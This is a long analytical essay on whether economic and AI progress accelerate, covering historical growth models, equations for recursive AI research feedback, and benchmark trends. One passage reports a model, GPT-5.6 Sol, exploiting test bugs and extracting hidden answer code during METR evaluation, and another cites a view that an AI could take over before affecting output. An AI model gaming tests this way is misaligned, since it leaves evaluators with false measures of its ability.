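The industrial revolution is the only acceleration with reasonably good figures for the periods both before and after it. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) offers no considered view, but reports that a very crude graph of doubling time against world output puts the event almost exactly on trend. Roodman's more careful test suggests a departure from the trend. He conceded to Garfinkel that output in 1820 has a p value of about 0.1 when he fits his model to data up to 1700.

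On its own, that is weak evidence of a break, since a correct model would miss by that much about one time in ten. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, which strengthens the evidence. Roodman tested 14 dates this way. If the model were right, three consecutive values above the 90th percentile would occur somewhere among them only about 1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because people notice unusual runs after the fact, but nineteenth-century growth still looks faster than the earlier trend predicts.

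The two results are easier to reconcile with the growth rates side by side. The right-hand column below shows growth without shocks for an economy of each period's middle size, calculated with Roodman's values of s and B, fitted to the whole series.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth from Roodman's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.19% | 0.36% |
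| 1700 to 1820 | 0.52% | 0.48% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.84% | 0.63% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950 to 2000 | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Actual growth rose about ninetyfold from the first period to the last, so an error of a factor of two is hard to see on a graph of the whole range. But the errors are systematic. Growth was slower than the equation predicts in every period before 1700, faster in every period from then until 2000, and slower again afterwards. Between 1500–1700 and 1870–1913, it rose elevenfold, while the equation predicts a rise of about two and a half times. A single large transition spread over two or three centuries would produce much the same pattern.

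World totals can also hide the beginning of a transition. The economic historian Anton Howes notes in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay that a great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. So even perfect figures for world output wouldn't show when the causes of the acceleration began.

#### Why Britain and not China

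Garfinkel's strongest historical argument against population as the main cause of new ideas is that the industrial revolution started in Britain rather than China. Britain produced a very large share of the key inventions. China had roughly thirty times as many people and was about as advanced, but historians generally think its technology hardly progressed in the same period. The contrast between North and South Korea also shows that institutions can change growth by a factor of ten without any comparable difference in population.

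If China would have industrialised a few centuries after Britain, Christiano considers that gap compatible with a smooth trend. Chance events in models like Roodman's can move a takeoff by about 500 years, so the gap is within the noise. China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, which at first sight suggests that its growth was accelerating too.

Garfinkel attributes much of that growth to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which let farmers use land unsuited to rice or wheat. He cites estimates that between 1600 and 1840 Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter, while industry's share of the economy halved. Christiano agreed that the population surge sounded like a blip, though he still thought another period of rapid innovation likely within 500 or 1,000 years. The Chinese case is good evidence that a large population wasn't enough to start an industrial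 revolution at a particular time, but weaker evidence against a long-run link between population and ideas, which could hold on average across many centuries and countries.

### What each reading implies for the future

If growth follows a smooth hyperbola, acceleration is normal and the slower growth since the 1960s needs explaining. But Roodman told Garfinkel that growth may well accelerate in episodes instead, and that he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of those episodes are in the past.

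Growth could still accelerate greatly even if it has come in separate jumps rather than followed a hyperbola. Garfinkel suggests that if growth has jumped twice, a forecaster who knows nothing else should probably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That estimate gives little indication of when the jump would come. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that replacing the hyperbola with growth modes would somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth this century but leave its conclusions about the same. This seems right about whether explosive growth is possible but too confident about the timing, since Hanson's method can't reliably predict when a growth mode will end.

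A one-off break in the growth trend gives much less reason to expect another. Another commenter on Garfinkel's essay suggests that people may have discovered most of the transformative inventions in two centuries, and that growth may fade as the rest run out. The record would then look like the first half of an S-curve, which the figures so far don't rule out.

However, unusual growth can't be dismissed just because it is unusual. Coefficient Giving's report on explosive growth notes that 3% growth around 1900 was also far outside anything seen before. Someone in 1700 who ruled out faster growth because it was unprecedented would have been wrong, whether the coming change was part of a hyperbola, a jump or a single break. Christiano draws a modest lesson from the record. On whether it implies another acceleration, his answer is "maybe, maybe not". He considers that enough to reject the assumption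 that the future will resemble the recent past, and otherwise he looks at what is happening in technology.

Particular technologies would matter more if the industrial revolution was a single break from trend. AI Impacts notes that its likely causes would then be specific developments of the time, which would mean that new technology can sometimes change the growth of the whole world economy. Someone who holds this view can still expect AI to do the same, but they have to argue from what AI can do, because one earlier case isn't enough to establish how often such breaks happen.

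## How strongly AI research feeds back on itself

AI research is a likely place for a new acceleration to start, because AI can do some of the research that improves it. Economists model this feedback with an equation they first wrote for human inventors. The parameters come from data on AI companies and benchmarks rather than estimates of ancient populations, but they are still very uncertain.

Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995:

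dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much mental work the software does with a given amount of computing power. L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.8, for example, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Kremer's general equation is the same, with λ = 1 and φ in place of 1 − β.

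Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If the number of human researchers stays fixed and β is above zero, growth slows as the software improves. But suppose AI systems do all the research. They run on a stock of computer chips, C, and more efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so

L = C · A

Putting this into the growth rate gives

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

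If the developer buys no more chips, C is constant and the equation reduces to the earlier power law, with scale exponent B = λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the benefit of extra AI labour then outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, B is 0.3 and each doubling of efficiency takes 0.81 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 4.7 years, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 5.3 years. With the two values swapped, B is −0.3, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, and the same gain takes 30 years. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation isn't enough for an explosion.

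Ord points out that this equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Developers could also use the extra labour to make their systems more intelligent, so he sees the model as something like a lower bound on what might happen.

Researchers often report the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Growth accelerates only if this ratio exceeds 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision include 1, but the range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

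These ratios are much higher than the one for the economy as a whole. The common estimate of φ = −2 means that β is 3, so λ/β is at most a third. An explosion driven by software alone is therefore plausible only if returns diminish much more slowly in AI research than in research generally. The estimates suggest this is the case, but they come from years when computing power was also growing fast.

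### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into links and measure each one by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI increases research effort, progress in AI accelerates without any extra chips or people when

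return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is assumed to be 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Comparisons between models suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so one more point takes about 15% more efficiency. With a return of 1, that takes about 15% more research. The feedback loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

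Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and his co-authors estimate it from Anthropic's experience. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

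The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would imply about 4% per point. Engineering labour is also only one input to research, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast.

However, the average effect over 16 points may be very different from the effect for the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the effect started near zero and rose steadily to give an average of 9%, it would now be about 17%, already above the threshold. With a twofold gain instead of a fourfold one, the current effect would be about 9%.

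The threshold depends on how fast software efficiency is improving. The table below recalculates it using other published estimates of that rate, still assuming that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
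| 3-fold | Initial training, the figure used | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software improvements | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold falls below 9% and the loop is already self-sustaining. A faster rise in research inputs would raise the threshold, because the same progress would then have taken more research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that inputs are now growing faster than the calculation assumes. Comparing 9% with 15% helps show what companies should measure, but it is weak evidence that the feedback is still below the threshold.

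A loop that passes the threshold can also fall back below it, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. For example, if a piece of code already runs at half the speed a chip allows, AI research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold back the rest.

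### More copies and broader ability

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli avoids this by dividing research into tasks that are weak links for one another. In this model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on them. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, millions of AI researchers wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, while if only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers have to cover more and more tasks.

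Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for the efficiency condition, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

The estimate for capability is higher but takes more steps. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes 50% of the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He infers from the time people need for 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

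These figures imply that better software alone would remove about 69% of the remaining human work in AI research each year. By comparison, American firms in the Jones–Tonetti study automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year. At Tadepalli's pace, weak links would matter much less. Even if research tasks had to be combined in fixed proportions, his other figures would give a capability return of about 1.35. But this assumes that AI research resembles METR's tasks, most of which have clear goals. Choosing a research direction could stay difficult for much longer than the trend suggests.

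Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the combinations. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The estimates of efficiency growth he combines range from 9% to more than threefold a year, so better data on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would reduce the uncertainty more than another measurement of how long a task AI can finish.

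### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Those researchers also need chips for experiments, and this is the main reason to doubt that software could improve explosively on its own. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to test their ideas. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nearly all the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't lead directly to a released model.

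How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If the two combine like cooking and serving in the restaurant example, and each is equally limiting at the start, unlimited AI labour would only double the pace of research. If good judgement can replace a large share of the experiments, progress could keep accelerating. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily one replaces the other by studying how AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as prices changed. Their results range from no substitution to easy substitution, so they don't settle the question.

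A related disagreement is about how large experiments must be to be useful. Better software partly relieves the shortage of computing power, because more efficient training lets the same chips run more small experiments. This helps only if results from small models carry over to large ones. If researchers have to test each idea near the scale of the latest models, experiments need more computing power as the models grow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

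The chips used for training may be a bottleneck too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Much of the apparent progress in software may therefore have been useful only with larger computers. If so, progress would slow sharply once the supply of chips stopped growing.

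Cunningham and colleagues discuss the possible reply that researchers looked for methods suited to large computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found different methods. The record can't show whether they would have succeeded, because software and computing power improved together. The historical data have the same problem, because population and technology also grew together.

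OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes computing power as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Chips are clearly too valuable to leave idle, but this doesn't show how much research would slow down without new ones.

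Running AI agents takes chips that could otherwise run experiments. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. By November the heaviest users were spending $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and more capable AI brings in money to buy more chips. The limited supply of chips is therefore a stronger argument against an explosion in AI progress within months, which is too little time to build many new chip factories, than against acceleration over a decade.

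### How long each round takes

Even a strong feedback loop can't run faster than its slowest necessary step. Jones's equation, like Roodman's, is continuous and has no time lags, but a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time".

In Solomonoff's example of AI systems that improve their own chips, the doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, reaching infinity after four years. Diminishing returns delay this only slightly. If each doubling takes 15% more research than the last, as it has for real chips, the series reaches infinity after 4.7 years.

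A minimum generation time changes much more. If every new generation of chips takes at least three months to make, the rounds last two years, one year, six months, and then three months each. From then on, speed grows 16-fold a year but never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that growth that happens in rounds leads to a singularity only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time and capability keeps rising without limit. If the rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity however large the improvement in each round. Rounds of 1 year, then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on all fit into about 20 months, so a singularity follows even if each round adds only the same fixed amount. Ord's result makes the shrinking of the rounds more important than how much each machine improves the next, which is what Good and Yudkowsky concentrated on.

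He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades, and improving the initial training of a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same. When improvement comes in rounds, growth is therefore usually faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. This kind of growth looks like a rare exception in the continuous equations.

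Ord describes a likely course for such an explosion. Progress is roughly exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually levels off. This looks a lot like one of Hanson's transitions between growth modes, even though it comes from a single feedback loop that strengthens gradually. A smooth mechanism can therefore produce a step in the growth rate, which is one reason we can infer so little about the cause of past growth from its shape.

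Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit. He defines a reproduction number R, like the one for an epidemic, which compares how much AI's help adds to research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. With a cycle of length τ, it can't grow faster than

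ln R / τ

If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers or chips the developer adds. Adding more of either can speed up progress, but in Burtsev's basic model it doesn't change whether R is above 1. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining may not look unusual.

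Burtsev also shows that several labs together can pass the threshold when none of them does alone. Suppose each improvement at a lab leads to another 0.7 of an improvement there, so the feedback within that lab dies out. If it also leads to 0.4 of an improvement at a rival, and the rival's improvements help the first lab equally, each improvement leads to 1.1 more in total and the effect grows. This supports Hanson's view that an acceleration could come from shared progress without one project leaving the others behind.

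Past growth rates can't show whether a singularity is coming. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, with the growth rate continuing to rise by 10 percentage points a month, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. Ord stresses that the lack of a singularity wouldn't make such growth safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

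### How much of the research AI does

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI. OpenAI released a report in September and a second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

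If agents complete 46% of a researcher's tasks and checking their work takes no time, the researcher can get through about 1.85 times as many tasks, compared with 1.3 times at 23%. The rise from 23% to 46% between March and October would then have raised productivity by about 43%. By Cunningham and colleagues' standard, that is enough for a self-sustaining loop only if OpenAI's models gained no more than about two points of capability in those seven months. That would be slow compared with Anthropic's models, which gained 16 points in less than twenty months.

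The calculation overstates how much AI helps, because it leaves out the time researchers spend checking its work and waiting for experiments. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so a higher success rate may partly reflect their learning which tasks agents do well. Success also varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Writing that code could become a weak link that limits the overall pace of research.

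OpenAI's September figures also show agents doing a lot of work while still depending on people. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. But over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote, and people still decided which research to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity.

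Anthropic's numbers also depend on what it measures. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, twice the productivity gain they reported in the survey. Judgement is harder to measure, but some evidence suggests that AI is improving at it. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.

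Outside evaluators see the same trend, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. There is good evidence that AI does a fast-growing share of the work in AI research. The evidence is much weaker on how far this speeds up the next generation of AI, which determines whether the feedback loop sustains itself.

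### The same equation in a different loop

The AI research loop has the same structure as the feedback loop in Kremer's model, except that chips replace land as the fixed resource and copies of AI systems replace children.

If the number of chips is fixed, each round of the new loop is weaker than in the old one. If land earned a third of income, doubling the level of technology let a Malthusian economy support eight times as many people. Doubling the efficiency of AI software only doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. The old loop could therefore accelerate with any φ above −2, while the new one needs φ above zero, even if no work is duplicated. The diminishing returns found in the wider economy would only just have stopped the acceleration in Kremer's model, but they would quickly slow progress in a loop based on software alone.

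The AI research loop could be fast because its rounds are short. A human generation lasts about 25 years, long enough for fifty six-month development cycles. A loop only slightly above its threshold could therefore change AI enormously within a few years, whereas the historical loop took millennia. But we can't use the growth of world output to estimate how quickly ideas run out in AI research or how quickly a developer can train a successor. Roodman's scale exponent of 0.55 for GWP describes a different loop, so we can't use it to predict the pace of this one.

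The historical loop also ran through the whole economy, so any acceleration had to appear in population or output, whereas AI research is only one industry. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, and broad ones, useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate first, because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm is faster, but not whether a company's strategy is wise. AI research could then speed up dramatically while gross world product grew at its usual rate.

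A slower loop connects AI research to the rest of the economy. More capable AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop is closer to the feedback behind past growth, because it depends on what the whole economy can produce and invest. Each round is likely to take years, because it requires finding customers and building factories and power stations.

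## Whether AI and the economy have moved gradually so far

World output is growing at about 3% a year, which is consistent with every view of AI's future. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a test that would separate some of these views once growth starts to change. It defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano also expected output to double over some eight-year period before it first doubled over two years.

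The economy would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years, because 1.19⁴ is roughly 2. Doubling in one year would take 100% growth. Growth is forecast to be 3.1% in 2026, so it would have to rise about sixfold for even the four-year doubling.

A slow takeoff in this sense would still feel sudden. In an example from *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI can do everything people do, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the numbers look like this:

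| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

If AI output triples every year, total output almost exactly doubles in four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so tripling is about the fastest AI output can grow without failing the test. If AI output grew tenfold a year, total output would rise by only an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

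Continuous acceleration easily passes the test for gradual growth. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the doubling before a one-year doubling would take about a year and a half. It would take more than four years only if B were above 2, which is higher than any estimate from the growth record.

Hanson's new growth mode could pass or fail the test. In his example of an economy that ends up doubling every 2.3 weeks, the new mode's effect on growth increases at least fifteenfold in a year. By a rough calculation, output would then grow by less than a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the example fails. The transition of about a decade that he described in 2023 would probably pass. Failing the test would therefore show that growth had changed abruptly, not that one project had taken over. Yudkowsky expects failure because he thinks an AI system could take over before it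 had much effect on GDP. If growth stays steady, output never doubles in either four years or one.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the test to estimates of past world output, mostly De Long's, and found two apparent failures. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as little as four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, although it had apparently never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. Every later acceleration passed the test, including the Industrial Revolution. The early figures are too unreliable to support a firm conclusion, but if they are roughly right, an abrupt takeoff would have a precedent in the spread of farming but none in the past five thousand years.

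### Jumps in past technologies

The data on individual technologies are better than the data on the ancient economy. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the progress came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. If someone reaches 800 five years later, that is a hundred years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

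The researchers checked 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten or more years' worth of progress, and 15 had one of a hundred or more, but the data for many of these jumps were too sparse or noisy to be sure of the earlier trend. Ten events caused jumps of more than a hundred years that were clearly outside the trend.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
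| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a rapid series of pyramids |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A much better cable |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 (military payloads) | Aeroplanes gained enough range |
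| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 | New design theory, very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New source of energy, huge investment |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 | Demand for a weapon of terror |
| Intercontinental missile | Speed of crossing, military | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | Working temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

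Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests causes for these jumps, mostly tentatively. Two of the clearest involve a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When that happened in 1919, the record speed quadrupled. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that a technology can improve smoothly and still have a sudden effect. But Grace thinks someone following rocket speeds could have predicted the later jump to missiles, so the effect of a threshold can sometimes be predicted.

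Christiano expects smooth progress in whatever people are trying hardest to improve, and data from AI Impacts gives this some support. Sixteen trends that measured one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends that measured something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3 jumps each, and none of those jumps was large. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but it isn't clear that they were a cheaper way to blow things up. Six trends is a small sample, though, and usefulness is harder to measure than size.

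The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend people expected, as the *Great Eastern* shows. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had followed something closer to a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The hyperbola had described past growth well and then failed, as von Foerster's did for population.

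Jumps also tended to come with changes in the growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for instance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of YBCO and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI ability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, much as in Hanson's growth modes.

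AI Impacts found large, clear jumps in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, but this overstates how common jumps are because it chose trends that looked likely to have them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, as a commenter on the survey supposes, the share would be 8%. Large jumps are therefore unusual, but not so rare that we can rule one out in AI.

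AI Impacts included two AI trends, and neither jumped ahead by as much as ten years of progress. Chess programs' ratings rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 program stands out for being four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that made image recognition much more accurate in 2012, was only a few years ahead, though AI Impacts had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

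Measuring jumps in years of progress makes a fast-moving field look smooth. A recent estimate is that the length of task AI can do doubles every 129 days. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be 28 doublings at once, an increase of about 300 million times. An AI system could be far more disruptive than any before it and still not count as a jump by this standard.

### How fast AI ability has risen

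METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI models complete in half of their attempts, has grown faster in recent years. METR (2026) calculated that it doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025 (3.6-fold growth per year), but every 89 days from 2024 onwards (17-fold). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 (7-fold), with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days.

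METR's measurements stopped being reliable as AI models' time horizons grew longer. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview later had one of at least 16 hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns against trusting any measurement above 16 hours.

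Cheating adds to the problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests, in one case extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. On the trend since 2023, going from 11 to 270 hours would take about twenty months. METR relied on other benchmarks to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This measure could therefore have missed a moderate jump or a slowdown in 2026.

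The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a few long tasks. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. Both trends are straight lines on the index, but each point represents a percentage gain rather than a fixed amount. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a rise of 14 points a year is equivalent to making software about seven times as efficient each year, and 6 points to making it a little over twice as efficient.

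#### A step or a curve

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. On three measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. Historians of the Industrial Revolution have the same difficulty telling a sudden change from a gradual acceleration.

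The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. The three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming tasks, which are easier to train models on because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems where models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest change would have been hard to detect.

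There is now evidence that the pace has changed again. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing researchers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did over the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

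Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but it describes much of the removed evidence as open to several interpretations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. The speed-up in 2024 didn't compound, and the index rose in a straight line for more than a year afterward. Two changes of pace are too few to show whether the one in late 2025 is another step of this kind or the start of a curve in which each speed-up arrives sooner than the last.

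Either way, the evidence counts against the idea that AI has progressed at a steady pace. It is much weaker evidence against steady economic growth, because Jones and others who expect only modest growth also assume that AI will improve quickly.

#### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is in computer security. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) later reported a surge in newly disclosed flaws after the model appeared, which suggests that AI was finding them in large numbers.

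Seven months is tiny compared with the jumps in AI Impacts' table, but at a doubling time of 129 days it amounts to about a threefold gain. Christiano can accept an advance of that size because earlier models could already do some of the same work. Yudkowsky's supporters can point out that a modest technical lead was enough to make a company change how it released its model. The case supports gradual progress in ability, but it also shows that a gradual improvement can have a sudden practical effect.

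#### Forecasts that were too slow

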